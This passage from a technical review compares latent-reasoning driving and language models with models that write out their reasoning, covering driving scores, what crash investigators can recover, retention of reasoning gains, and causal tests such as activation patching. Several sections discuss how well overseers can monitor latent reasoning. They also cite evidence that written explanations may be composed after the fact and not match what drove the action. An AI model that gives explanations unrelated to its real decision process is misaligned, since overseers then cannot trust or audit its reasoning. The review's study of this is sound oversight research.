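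R = [A₀, W₁, A₁, W₂, A₂, W₃, A₃, W₄, A₄, W₅]

The model generates two such futures, the second conditioned on the first, and then outputs its final path. The reasoning takes (10 + 2) × 5 × 2 = 120 tokens. Only the world-model tokens are strictly latent, because the proposed movements use the same vocabulary as the final path and software can plot them on a map.

To train the model, Tan and colleagues sampled proposals from a frozen copy that did not reason. For each proposal, they took the recorded positions of the other road users and recalculated them as seen from a car that had followed the proposal. An encoder turned the result into the target for the world-model tokens. The loss adds the usual prediction loss for movements to the squared distance between predicted and target world states:

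L = L(movements) + 0.1 · L(world)

The other road users in these targets always do what they did in the recording. Even if the proposal is to pull out in front of a van, the target shows the van driving on. The model therefore learns how the recorded traffic would look from a different position, but not how other drivers would respond. Its predictions could mislead an engineer who reads them as "what the model thought the van would do".

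Tan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only how close the final path came to the human driver's. Like the answer-only losses in language models, this reward does not measure whether the intermediate predictions stay accurate or readable.

*LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) instead trains latent tokens to match the internal features of two larger vision systems. The model, with two or eight billion parameters, produces 36 tokens about motion and 12 about geometry. The motion tokens, 12 each for the short, medium and long term, match features from Cosmos, a video model that predicts how a scene will change. The geometry tokens match features from VGGT, which recovers three-dimensional structure from images. Small networks called adapters convert the latent tokens into a format that can be compared with these features. The adapters also receive the camera image, but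 with random parts masked so that they cannot predict the features from the pixels alone.

The training loss has three parts:

L = a · L(path) + b · L(motion) + b · L(geometry)

In the first phase, a is 0.01 and b is 1, so the model mostly learns to represent the scene. Luo and colleagues also block the path tokens from attending to the image, so everything the planner needs must pass through the latent tokens. In the second phase, they swap the two weights and remove the block. This improves the use of fine visual detail, but it also lets the planner bypass the latent tokens. Someone who reads the latent tokens correctly may therefore still miss what determined the path. A language model can similarly bypass its written reasoning by attending directly to a misleading hint in the question.

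*Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) introduced LECDrive, a driving model that learns to produce maps a person could read. It adds 24 tokens after each camera's image tokens in a seven-billion-parameter model. The first eight learn to reproduce the features of DINOv3, a general image model. The next eight learn to label each pixel as a vehicle, pedestrian, traffic sign, traffic light, road marking, road edge or background. The last eight learn the distance to each pixel, up to 60 metres. Two other vision models supply the training labels, with SAM 3 providing the categories and DepthAnything 3 the distances. During training, small networks called perception heads produce the maps from the hidden states at these tokens in four of the model's 28 layers.

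The developers call this a chain because later groups of tokens can draw on earlier ones. But the tokens are placeholders in the input, and the model processes them all in a single pass, whereas each of Coconut's latent tokens needs its own pass. LECDrive's tokens improve the model's representation of the scene without adding serial steps, so they can't do everything that a long written argument can.

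ColaVLA replaces written reasoning with a choice among standard manoeuvres. Its seven-billion-parameter language model first processes the whole scene. A small network then keeps 256 of about 1,200 scene tokens, choosing those that seem most relevant given the car's speed and direction. In a second pass, the language model scores a set of manoeuvres, such as cruising straight or braking hard, which Peng and colleagues derived by grouping similar paths in the training data. A third pass turns the highest-scoring manoeuvre into a path. The model learned from written questions and answers about driving early in training, but no text supervises these steps.

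### Designs that keep text for training only

VERDI distils written explanations into a 58-million-parameter planner that cannot generate text. For every recorded drive, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model explains what is in the scene, what the other road users do and what the car does. A text encoder turns each explanation into a vector. The planner has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, and a training loss pulls the features at each stage towards the vector for the matching explanation.

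The large model generates its explanations of the car's actions in hindsight, using the path the human driver took and an image of the road at the end of that path. An explanation might be that the driver slowed for a cyclist, but nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. VERDI's features therefore reflect a plausible account of human driving, which may differ from the driver's actual reasons and from what determines the planner's output.

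The content of the text has some effect. In tests on a smaller version of the planner, the best explanations reduced the average error from 2.08 to 1.94 metres. Replacing them with random vectors raised it to 4.90 metres.

A few designs also train a decoder to turn latent tokens back into language. *GeoVLDrive* (2026) describes OneVL as having two decoders, one for language and one for future camera frames. According to *DriveFoundry* (2026), when OneVL is driving, it processes its latent tokens in the initial pass over the input and does not decode the reasoning. The driver and the event log therefore receive a planned path without the explanation that the language decoder learned to produce.

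Robot models follow the same pattern. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) trains a robot model so that a small frozen language model, Qwen3-0.6B, can write out a task plan from four of the robot model's latent tokens. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), a small network links a robot's action tokens to descriptions of each phase of the task. The developers do not save that network with the finished model. LECDrive's developers also discard its perception heads before use.

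An investigator is much better off if the original decoder has been kept, even if it never runs while the car is driving. After a crash, an engineer could reconstruct the latent tokens from the model's weights and the recorded camera images, then decode them. Without the original decoder, someone has to train a new one and show that it works.

A driving model can also reason in images. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes how the model in FutureSightDrive generates frames of the expected future as intermediate steps. People can look at these frames without an extra decoder, but they can't tell from a picture of a braking lorry why the car changed lane.

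### How well the latent models drive

Researchers test the main systems in different ways. On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, they measure the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's. Tan and colleagues do the same on a larger dataset, PhysicalAI-AV. NAVSIM gives a score from 0 to 100 that combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce a scene's score to zero. As baselines, holding a constant speed scores 20.6, and a small network given only the car's own motion scores 65.6.

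| System and size | Test | Result | Baselines | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCDrive, 0.5 billion | PhysicalAI-AV, error over 6.4 s | 1.63 m | No reasoning 1.76 m, text 1.65 m | No figure |
| LaST-VLA, 8 billion | NAVSIM v1 | 91.3 | No reasoning 86.0, text 87.2 | No figure |
| LECDrive, 7 billion | NAVSIM v1 | 89.8 | Same base model 86.0 | 0.85 s |
| ColaVLA, 7 billion | nuScenes, error over 3 s | 0.30 m | SOLVE-VLM, with text, 0.28 m | 0.73 s |
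| VERDI, 58 million | nuScenes, error over 3 s | 0.65 m | Same planner without text training 0.72 m | 0.22 s |

The two nuScenes results are not comparable because ColaVLA receives precise data on the car's own motion and VERDI does not. Zeng and Dong ask developers to publish time, memory and the number of simulated steps alongside driving scores. Times are missing for LCDrive and LaST-VLA, which makes their speed hard to judge. Tan and colleagues describe LCDrive as faster than reasoning in text, but its standard setting generates 120 reasoning tokens, while the text model's explanations averaged 72. Shorter settings, with 24 to 60 tokens, would support the claim better.

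LCDrive's lead over the text model is also less certain than it looks. The text model had far more training data, but only LCDrive had a round of reinforcement learning. Before that round, the text model was slightly more accurate, and 0.9% of its clips contained a collision within five seconds, compared with 1.6% of LCDrive's. After it, LCDrive's collision rate fell to 0.8%.

In Tan and colleagues' table, the text model did better than LCDrive in nine of 15 types of scene, although they write that LCDrive did better in every type. When another car cut in, for example, the text model's average error was 1.88 metres and LCDrive's was 2.39. LCDrive was clearly better in general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips, and the two were level on average across the other 14 types. The scenes where the text model did better include many in which the car has to respond to someone else, which are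 often the ones a crash investigator will care about.

LaST-VLA offers a cleaner comparison, because Luo and colleagues tested four versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The model scored 86.0 with no reasoning, 87.2 with written reasoning, 89.8 with latent tokens that had no targets of their own, and 91.3 when those tokens had the motion and geometry targets. Unsupervised latent tokens therefore beat both written reasoning and no reasoning, though they did worse than supervised ones and their score was still fluctuating late in training. Luo and colleagues' claim that leaving latent tokens unsupervised degrades planning is broader than these results support.

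Written reasoning can make driving worse in some scenes. Luo and colleagues cite this finding from work on two earlier systems, AdaThinkDrive and AutoVLA, and argue that a planner may follow a mistaken description instead of what the camera shows. In a more direct comparison, *STEER* reports a NAVSIM score of 90.8 when the model was forced to reason in every scene and 91.2 when it could choose when to reason. In LCDrive's tests, the model that reasoned in text did worse than the non-reasoning model in three types of scene, including passing a stationary obstacle, but the two were trained on different data.

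In *STEER*, always writing out the reasoning and doing so only sometimes differ by just 0.4 points, so occasional harm is a weak argument for removing the text altogether. STEER and CAR-VLA both still write out their reasoning in some scenes, and they score 91.2 and 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, almost the same as LaST-VLA's 91.3. These results are reasonable evidence against the claim that good planning requires latent reasoning, though speed is a stronger argument for using it.

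The latent tokens also account for only part of some of the gains. LECDrive improved on its base model by 3.8 points, but 2.5 of those came from a new way of representing the path, before any latent tokens were added. Adding the latent tokens without the new path format improved the base model by 3.1 points. In ColaVLA, removing the latent reasoning increased the average error by less than 2 centimetres.

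The results differ in simulators where the car's decisions affect what happens next. NeuroNCAP puts the car in near-collisions and rates it out of five. ColaVLA scored 3.48 in the results table, although the accompanying text gives 3.16. ImpromptuVLA, which reasons in text, scored 2.06.

On HugSim, another simulator, VERDI scored 0.200 out of 1 and the same planner without text training scored 0.186. An Alpamayo model with 11 billion parameters scored 0.041. It avoided collisions far better than VERDI but completed just 4% of its routes, so it was probably barely moving. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about the value of written reasoning.

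### What an engineer or crash investigator can still see

Suppose a car pulls out to pass a parked van and hits a pedestrian who was walking in front of the van. A model that writes its reasoning might have logged "nudge left to pass the parked van". The log doesn't mention the pedestrian, so an investigator would first ask whether the model had detected one. The latent designs leave different evidence.

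| System | Available from normal operation | Recoverable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LCDrive | Two candidate paths of five seconds each, and the final path | Predicted positions of road users, if someone trains a decoder |
| LaST-VLA | The final path | Features in the format of Cosmos and VGGT, if the adapters survive |
| LECDrive | The final path | Pixel labels and distances, if the perception heads survive |
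| ColaVLA | A score for each manoeuvre, and which scene tokens the model kept | More detail on the scene tokens, with suitable probes |
| VERDI | Detected road users, a lane map, everyone's predicted path, and the final path | Similarity of its features to sample explanations, if the text encoder and projection layers survive |

With VERDI, the investigator could answer the first question by checking whether the pedestrian is on the perception stage's list of detected road users. If so, the next stage gives the pedestrian's predicted path, which might show them stopping at the edge of the van. These outputs come from VERDI's modular design, and the planner it builds on provides them too, without any training on explanations.

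With LECDrive, an engineer could run the saved camera images through the model again and attach the perception heads. If the segmentation map showed no pedestrian, the failure probably began with perception. If the map did show the pedestrian, the engineer would know that the latent tokens contained the pedestrian, but not whether the planner had used that information. The map can also be wrong, because eight tokens have to summarise a whole camera view. LECDrive's developers acknowledge that using so few tokens may be a bottleneck.

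With LCDrive, the investigator could plot the two candidate paths and see that neither involved waiting behind the van. That would be valuable because it shows what the model proposed as well as what it did. The candidates are also related to the final path. In a version of LCDrive that received the true positions of other road users, the final path was on average 0.58 metres from the nearer candidate, and it was closer to the human driver's path than the candidates were. The final path's closeness to a candidate doesn't prove that the candidates caused it, since the same camera images could have led to both.

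LCDrive's prediction of what the pedestrian would do is much harder to recover. Tan and colleagues state that the model's latent tokens can't easily be converted into something a person can interpret. The predicted scenes in their paper's figures come from the version with true positions, because LCDrive itself has no decoder for them.

The developer would also need to have logged the candidates, because LCDrive picks its movements partly at random and running it again on the same images can produce different ones. The log would take little storage. The two candidates consist of 100 movement tokens in total, and with 1,024 possible movements each token takes 10 bits, so both fit in 125 bytes.

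Some failures could be explained from the saved camera image, without access to the model's reasoning. Luo and colleagues examined cases where LaST-VLA scored very badly and found that most involved sharp turns or complex junctions, where the path left the front camera's view.

All five designs omit the reason for the choice. Suppose the car had crossed a solid line to get around the van. A perception map could show the line, and the candidate paths could show that the model proposed crossing it twice. Neither would show whether the model had failed to treat the line as a restriction or had treated the van as sufficient reason to cross it. An engineer would fix these two faults differently. A written explanation could at least distinguish between them.

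### Whether written driving explanations match the driving

The loss is smaller if the written explanations were unreliable to begin with, and there is some evidence that they were. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a study in which people judged the reasoning of a leading driving VLA. The results were inconclusive on whether better reasoning went with better driving. Explanations could sound plausible but have little basis in the scene, contradict themselves, or connect only loosely to what the car did. Tan and colleagues mention a more obvious mismatch, in which the written direction is left but the path goes right.

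An overseer can use a mismatch of this kind. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking the explanation against the path while the car is driving. If the text says "yield to the cyclist" and the path speeds up, the system can raise an alarm even if nobody knows which is wrong. This check isn't possible when a car produces only a path. LCDrive's candidates could support a weaker check, such as raising an alarm when the final path is far from both candidates, but it would miss cases where the model misjudges the scene and all three paths agree.

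Agreement between the explanation and the path is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could in effect choose the path first and then write an explanation that fits. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that existing driving evaluations don't directly test whether the explanation's content accounts for the path. It proposes changing the explanation and observing the path. One of its tests replaces the explanation with meaningless tokens of the same length. If the path stays the same, the model didn't need the explanation's content. Another test removes from the image the object that the explanation refers to, then checks whether both the explanation and the path change.

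The complaints about written reasoning have opposite implications for oversight. If the path often doesn't depend on the text, the text is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. If flawed text causes planning errors, as Luo and colleagues argue, then the text influences the path, and an overseer who reads it sees part of the cause. Both complaints can hold, for different models or for one model in different scenes, so a reviewer needs results for the particular model that the latent version would replace.

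Developers can also try to make the explanations more accurate. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), the training explanations come from a conventional rule-based planner, which records the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to its path. Software converts this record into text. These explanations describe how the planner chose its path, unlike VERDI's, which are written in hindsight. A VLA trained on these examples may still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it would need the same tests.

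None of the driving papers discussed here measures the monitorability of written reasoning or of what replaces it. *Drive the Thoughts* comes closest, but it studies models that write out their reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that latent reasoning may produce good actions and still be "hard to certify".

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could choose a behaviour, such as speeding up towards an amber light, and label a set of scenes for it. One monitor would read a text model's written explanations, and another would get the candidate paths, maps and hidden states of a latent model with similar driving ability. A third would see only the final paths, to show how much the other two add. Peng and colleagues call ColaVLA interpretable, and LECDrive's developers say the same of their model. So far, this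 means only that people can look at some of the intermediate outputs. Nobody has measured how many dangerous decisions they would catch by doing so.

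## Measuring how much capability survives

Results from driving models are hard to compare because models that write out their reasoning often differ in other ways from models that don't. With language models, a reviewer can avoid this problem by training three versions of one base model on the same problems. One version writes out its reasoning, one reasons in latent tokens, and one answers immediately, as a baseline with no chain of thought (no-CoT). Without the baseline, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the latent version scored nearly as well as the one that writes out its reasoning only because the problems needed little reasoning.

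### How much of the gain survives

The three accuracy scores give the share of the reasoning gain that the latent model keeps:

share retained = (latent − no-CoT) / (written − no-CoT)

A latent model keeps 100% if it matches the written version and 0% if it does no better than answering immediately. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared all these versions on GSM8K-Aug, the equation-only arithmetic set. The last column applies the formula to the resulting scores.

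| Base model | Version | Correct | Tokens | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | No-CoT | 16.8% | 3.2 | |
| | Written | 41.6% | 31.0 | |
| | Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 66% |
| | CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 102% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1 billion | No-CoT | 30.1% | 4.2 | |
| | Written | 59.4% | 29.7 | |
| | Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 19% |
| | CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 88% |

On the Llama model, CODI keeps (56.0 − 30.1) / (59.4 − 30.1) = 25.9 / 29.3, or 88%, of the gain, and it uses less than half as many tokens as the written version. Coconut keeps only 19% of the gain on the same model.

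The test has 1,319 problems, so chance could move CODI's 88% by about 12 points either way if the three scores varied independently. The real margin is probably smaller because all the versions answer the same problems, but retraining from a different random start would add some variation. CODI's 102% on GPT-2 is best read as a tie with written reasoning.

### Why published scores disagree

Coconut's 35.7% on the Llama model is almost ten points below the 45.3% published by Shen and colleagues, who trained Coconut as a comparison for CODI. Hao and colleagues never trained Coconut on this model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that Shen and colleagues used different training settings, and they trust their own result because Hao and colleagues reached only 31.7% with a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

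Other papers report scores in between or lower. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.0% for Coconut on the one-billion-parameter model, and *Sep-Latent* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.2%. Using each paper's own baselines, Coconut's share is 47% for Shen and colleagues and 16% for Xu and colleagues. Li and colleagues don't report a baseline without CoT. There is no single reliable figure for Coconut, so a reviewer has to measure the particular model on offer.

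The written model's score also varies between papers, and a poorly trained written model makes any latent method look better. Five papers report scores between 56.2% and 63.0% for the same Llama model on the same test. Sep-Latent, a method that compresses each step into the punctuation that follows it, scores 56.8%. It keeps 102% of the gain from written reasoning when measured against its own paper's written baseline of 56.2%, but would keep 82% against a baseline of 63.0%.

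Token counts have a similar problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe count 13.2 tokens per problem for CODI, while Xu and colleagues count 7.2, apparently because Xu and colleagues include only the six latent tokens and the answer. Token counts are also a poor guide to time if a model processes many tokens together. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* describes LOTUS, a recurrent-depth method that runs the same layers several times over 150 latent positions, far more than the number of tokens in a written solution. Yet at three billion parameters, LOTUS takes 133 milliseconds for the reasoning phase, compared with 339 for written reasoning and 88 for CODI. A reviewer should therefore ask for measured times as well as token counts.

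### A puzzle that breaks the formula

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In a ProsQA problem, the model reads dozens of statements such as "every bompus is a wumpus" and must say which of the invented categories Tom belongs to. On GPT-2, the no-CoT baseline scored 76.0%, written reasoning 74.2% and Coconut 98.0%. The formula gives 22.0 / −1.8, or about −1,200%, which is meaningless. The share retained is useful only when written reasoning clearly beats the no-CoT baseline.

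Coconut's 22-point lead over the baseline still needs explaining. Hao and colleagues argued that latent tokens let the model explore several paths through the categories in parallel. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites their published score of 97.0% as evidence that latent reasoning is good at exploration.

But the two models also differed in their training. Coconut was trained on worked solutions, while the no-CoT baseline was trained only on questions and answers. Coconut on GPT-2 also made 50 passes over the training data, compared with 25 for the baseline. Either difference could have raised Coconut's accuracy even if the latent tokens contributed nothing at test time.

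### One model trained in three modes

To separate these explanations, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer in all three ways, with marker tokens to select the mode. The training loss has a term for each mode, so all three modes use the same weights and benefit from the same data.

| Model | Arithmetic: at once | Arithmetic: latent | Arithmetic: written | ProsQA: at once | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
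|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

On both sets of logic puzzles, models scored within 0.4 points of the same result whether they used latent reasoning or answered immediately. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 94.2% on ProsQA when answering immediately, compared with 76.0% for the separately trained baseline. Most of the apparent gain from latent reasoning therefore came from the training that both modes shared.

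On arithmetic, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Only CODI on GPT-2 did clearly better with latent tokens than without them. However, these results probably understate how well latent reasoning can work, because the joint training seems to have damaged it. CODI on Llama scored 56.0% when trained in the usual way. The jointly trained version, which a developer would not deploy, had latent reasoning as one of three modes and scored 33.7% in that mode, lower than when it answered immediately.

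The design came from Cywiński and colleagues, whose CODI model on the same Llama base scored 36.7% when answering immediately, 41.6% with latent tokens and 42.1% with written reasoning. By the formula, latent reasoning kept 91% of the gain from written reasoning in their model, but that gain was only 5.4 points. The arithmetic results of this control evidently depend a lot on how the joint training goes. The results on logic puzzles are much more consistent.

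### Stopping the model early

The early-stopping test needs no retraining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-reasoning marker into the ordinary latent models, which use six latent tokens, after zero to five tokens. They then compared each early answer with the answer after all six.

Suppose a model answers 12 with no latent tokens, and 9, 15, 9, 9, 9 and 9 with one through six. Its early answer first matches the final one after one token, but it stops changing only after three, which is 50% of the six-token budget. For the models that reason in writing, the researchers removed whole steps instead of latent tokens.

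On logic puzzles, the latent models' answers became stable after an average of 0% to 4% of their tokens, and were nearly always fixed before latent reasoning began. The written models needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the same puzzles. On arithmetic, CODI needed 54% of its tokens on GPT-2 and 38% on Llama, while Coconut needed 69% and 23%. The low figure for Coconut on Llama is consistent with its small share of the reasoning gain.

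The test measures only whether an answer changes, so an answer that stops changing early may still be wrong. The number of tokens needed also varies widely between problems. CODI on Llama needed about 2.3 of its six tokens on average, but some problems needed all or nearly all six.

Hao and colleagues saw a spread of possible next steps after one latent token, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result on logic puzzles changes how to interpret it. If Hao and colleagues had asked the model for its answer instead of the next step, it would probably have given the same answer as with no latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model may search while it reads the question, or when it does use latent tokens, but its success doesn't depend on those tokens.

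### Training or latent computation

The early-stopping test suggests a way to divide up a latent model's lead over the no-CoT baseline. If Z is the accuracy of the finished latent model when it gets no latent tokens, then:

latent − no-CoT = (Z − no-CoT) + (latent − Z)

The first bracket is the gain from training, and the second is the gain from using latent tokens when the model answers. Coconut on GPT-2 gave the same ProsQA answers with zero latent tokens, so Z equals the full score of 98.0% and all 22 points of the lead came from training.

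It is harder to tell how much latent computation contributes to arithmetic, because stopping early also puts the model in a situation it was never trained for. In LOTUS, the finished three-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% with its usual six rounds of computation and 22.7% with one, below the 38.3% of a model trained to answer immediately. Part of the drop must come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, so early stopping tends to exaggerate the contribution of latent computation.

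The three-mode control has the opposite bias if joint training weakens the latent mode. When both tests give the same result, as they do on logic puzzles, the conclusion is fairly safe. On arithmetic, early stopping shows that CODI's answers depend on its latent tokens, but the control doesn't establish how much those tokens help.

The three-mode CODI model on Llama allows a rough estimate. Its at-once mode scored 36.1%, 6.0 points above the separate no-CoT baseline. If ordinary CODI training helps as much, it accounts for about a quarter of CODI's 25.9-point lead, and latent computation would account for most of the rest. Coconut's lead on Llama is only 5.6 points, so the same reasoning leaves little that clearly comes from latent computation.

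### Larger models

A high share on a one-billion-parameter model doesn't guarantee a high share on a larger one. *Bridging the Gap* reports the scores needed to calculate this share at three model sizes, again on GSM8K. The percentages in brackets are the shares retained.

| Base model | No-CoT | Written | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.0 (97%) | 42.6 (100%) | 44.1 (106%) |
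| Llama, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 52.7 (81%) | 56.1 (92%) | 57.3 (96%) |
| Llama, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 60.8 (68%) | 62.3 (72%) | 70.0 (95%) |

CODI's accuracy rises with model size, but written reasoning improves faster, so the share of written reasoning's accuracy that CODI retains falls from 97% to 68%. LOTUS largely avoids this decline. When the training solutions are in full sentences, it also nearly matches written reasoning, with 68.1% accuracy against 68.4%, and cuts the reasoning time from 964 to 141 milliseconds. LOTUS's results are the strongest so far for replacing short written solutions entirely.

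The decline does not appear on every benchmark. The three-billion-parameter CODI model averaged 62.1% on three other arithmetic tests, the same as written reasoning. On one of them, MultiArith, the no-CoT model already scored 88.7%. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into similar problems, CODI kept only 64% of the gain. A reviewer should calculate this share separately for each test and, where possible, for each solution length.

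A larger model may even score lower with Coconut than when it answers directly. Li and colleagues used Coconut to train the same three-billion-parameter base model and got 12.0% on GSM8K-Aug, less than a third of the no-CoT score in the table above.

### Harder problems and longer reasoning

GSM8K solutions rarely have more than six steps, and LOTUS has six blocks of latent tokens, one for each step. Li and colleagues used a tougher test, training models on MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared written solutions with CODI and their own method, PMPS, which aligns groups of latent tokens with groups of written ones.

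| Base model | Written | CODI | PMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 21.0%, 120 tokens | 8.8%, 15 tokens | 11.0%, 15 tokens |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 38.6%, 132 tokens | 17.6%, 18 tokens | 19.6%, 18 tokens |

Without a no-CoT baseline, the exact share of the gain that PMPS keeps is unknown, but it is at most 52% on Llama and 51% on Qwen3. Those figures assume a baseline score of zero, and any higher baseline would lower them. Even the written solutions here were short by current standards, at about 130 tokens.

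Adding latent tokens may not close the gap with written reasoning. In *ImgCoT* (2026), a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of latent tokens grew. The developers suspect that the model had too little training data to learn to use so many.

Generating more attempts has not helped much either. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, got varied attempts at each GSM8K problem from a GPT-2 Coconut model by randomly switching off some of its internal values. With 32 attempts, at least one was right on 44.4% of problems. But the best method for picking an answer, a trained scoring model, raised accuracy only from 31.1% to 33.4%. Similar scoring methods bring much larger gains for written reasoning. A comparison based on one attempt per problem therefore misses part of what a model that reasons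 in writing can do with more computing time.

In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and longer reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Model and training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, Coconut | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| 8 billion, written | 30.0% | 28.3% |
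| 8 billion, hybrid | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| 14 billion, Coconut | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| 14 billion, written | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| 14 billion, hybrid | 32.5% | 31.7% |

Coconut kept at most 34% to 53% of the gain, by the same upper-limit estimate as before. The gap also appeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The 14-billion-parameter Coconut model scored 29.3%, not far above guessing, while the written version scored 43.9%. Coconut is a weak representative of latent reasoning, though, since CODI did much better on the smaller Llama models.

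Some methods described as latent reasoning score higher on AIME. *CoTS* (2026) reports 78.9% across the 2024 to 2026 competitions with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, compared with 71.1% for Soft Thinking. But Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training, feeds the model a probability-weighted blend of word vectors at each step rather than compressing a written solution into a few latent tokens. A good score for this kind of method isn't evidence that a few distilled vectors can replace a long solution.

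The hybrid models in the table switch between text and latent reasoning as they work. They match the text models after the same kind of supervised training and slightly outperform comparable ones after reinforcement learning. At eight billion parameters, the hybrid cut the average number of generation steps from about 2,300 to 1,100. Of the remaining steps, 37% were latent, so the model still wrote roughly 700 tokens per problem.

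Smaller hybrids show the same pattern. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out about a fifth of the tokens in each step, chosen for how much information they carry, and to replace the rest with latent tokens. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave a relative 5.1% higher average accuracy than earlier fully latent methods. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that compressed only parts of its reasoning scored 99.2% on MultiArith with 45 tokens, compared with 100% and 195 tokens for full written reasoning. It lost more accuracy on GSM-Hard, where the calculations are longer. For long reasoning, these results so far support replacing only part of the text with latent tokens.

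## Testing what the latent tokens cause

Removing the latent tokens shows whether a model's answers depend on them, but not what the tokens contribute. In Walt's problem, researchers can use the logit lens to read 24 and then 28 from CODI's latent tokens before the model answers 13. The readout would be the same whether the model computed 24, used it to compute 28 and then used 28 to get 13, or computed 13 another way while reading the question and never used 24 or 28. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to change a latent token and see what happens to the answer.

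A control experiment shows that a readout can mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compares two GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, one trained with CODI and the other with learned placeholders in place of the latent tokens. The placeholders are the same for every problem, and that model never feeds a hidden state back into itself. It solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI, yet the words decoded from its placeholder positions matched a correct intermediate result more often than the words decoded from CODI's latent tokens.

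### Three ways to interfere

Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the team ends up with 8 + 16 = 24 members. A researcher who suspects that one latent token stores the 16 can test this in several ways.

Ablation removes the token or overwrites it with something uninformative, such as zeros. If the answer changes, it depended on something at that position, though not necessarily the 16. If the answer stays the same, the model can reach it without the token but may still use the token when it's there.

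Perturbation changes the token without replacing it. Adding random noise tests how sensitive the answer is to the exact vector. Researchers can also push the vector in a direction that a probe associates with some property, such as "this request is harmful", to test whether that property affects what the model does.

Activation patching replaces the token with one from another problem. It is the most informative test because we can predict a particular answer. If the replacement comes from a problem whose second result was 30, the model should now answer 8 + 30 = 38. General damage to the model could easily produce a wrong answer, but rarely 38. If the replacement comes from a problem that also has 8 and 16 as intermediate results, the answer should stay at 24.

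The result of replacing latent tokens can depend on what replaces them. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in latent tokens before choosing a chess move. After reinforcement learning, 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing the latent tokens with one fixed vector, which contained nothing about the board, made no measurable difference, and neither did adding noise. Removing the tokens reduced performance slightly. Replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9%.

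The test with the fixed vector shows that the content of the latent tokens hardly mattered, at least for making legal moves. A vector of exact zeros probably breaks the computation because it is so unlike the model's usual inputs. Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the latent tokens were essential.

This complicates the results of *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which zeroed one latent token at a time in Coconut and CODI models with up to four billion parameters. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. The raw rates may include damage from the zeros. The gap between the two tasks is more informative because the intervention was the same in both. It suggests that the models relied more on their latent tokens for arithmetic.

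### The numbers CODI stores

The clearest evidence that latent tokens contribute to a model's answers comes from Cywiński and colleagues, who patched a CODI model with one billion parameters. They used 20 problem templates like the one about the team, filled with numbers from 1 to 10. Using the logit lens, they read the first intermediate result from the third of six latent tokens and the second from the fifth. Both results appeared with high probability even when the model answered incorrectly, so the readout alone could not show that the model used them.

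Cywiński and colleagues then replaced one latent token at a time with an average of tokens from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate results as the original. When the results differed, replacing the third or fifth token noticeably lowered accuracy, but replacing any other token did not. The model was therefore using the stored numbers, and it could use numbers from problems with different wording.

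They also replaced only the fifth token and checked for the specific wrong answer, like the 38 above. The model gave it much more often than after a random replacement, though not very often. The question still contained the original numbers, from which the model can partly work out the answer.

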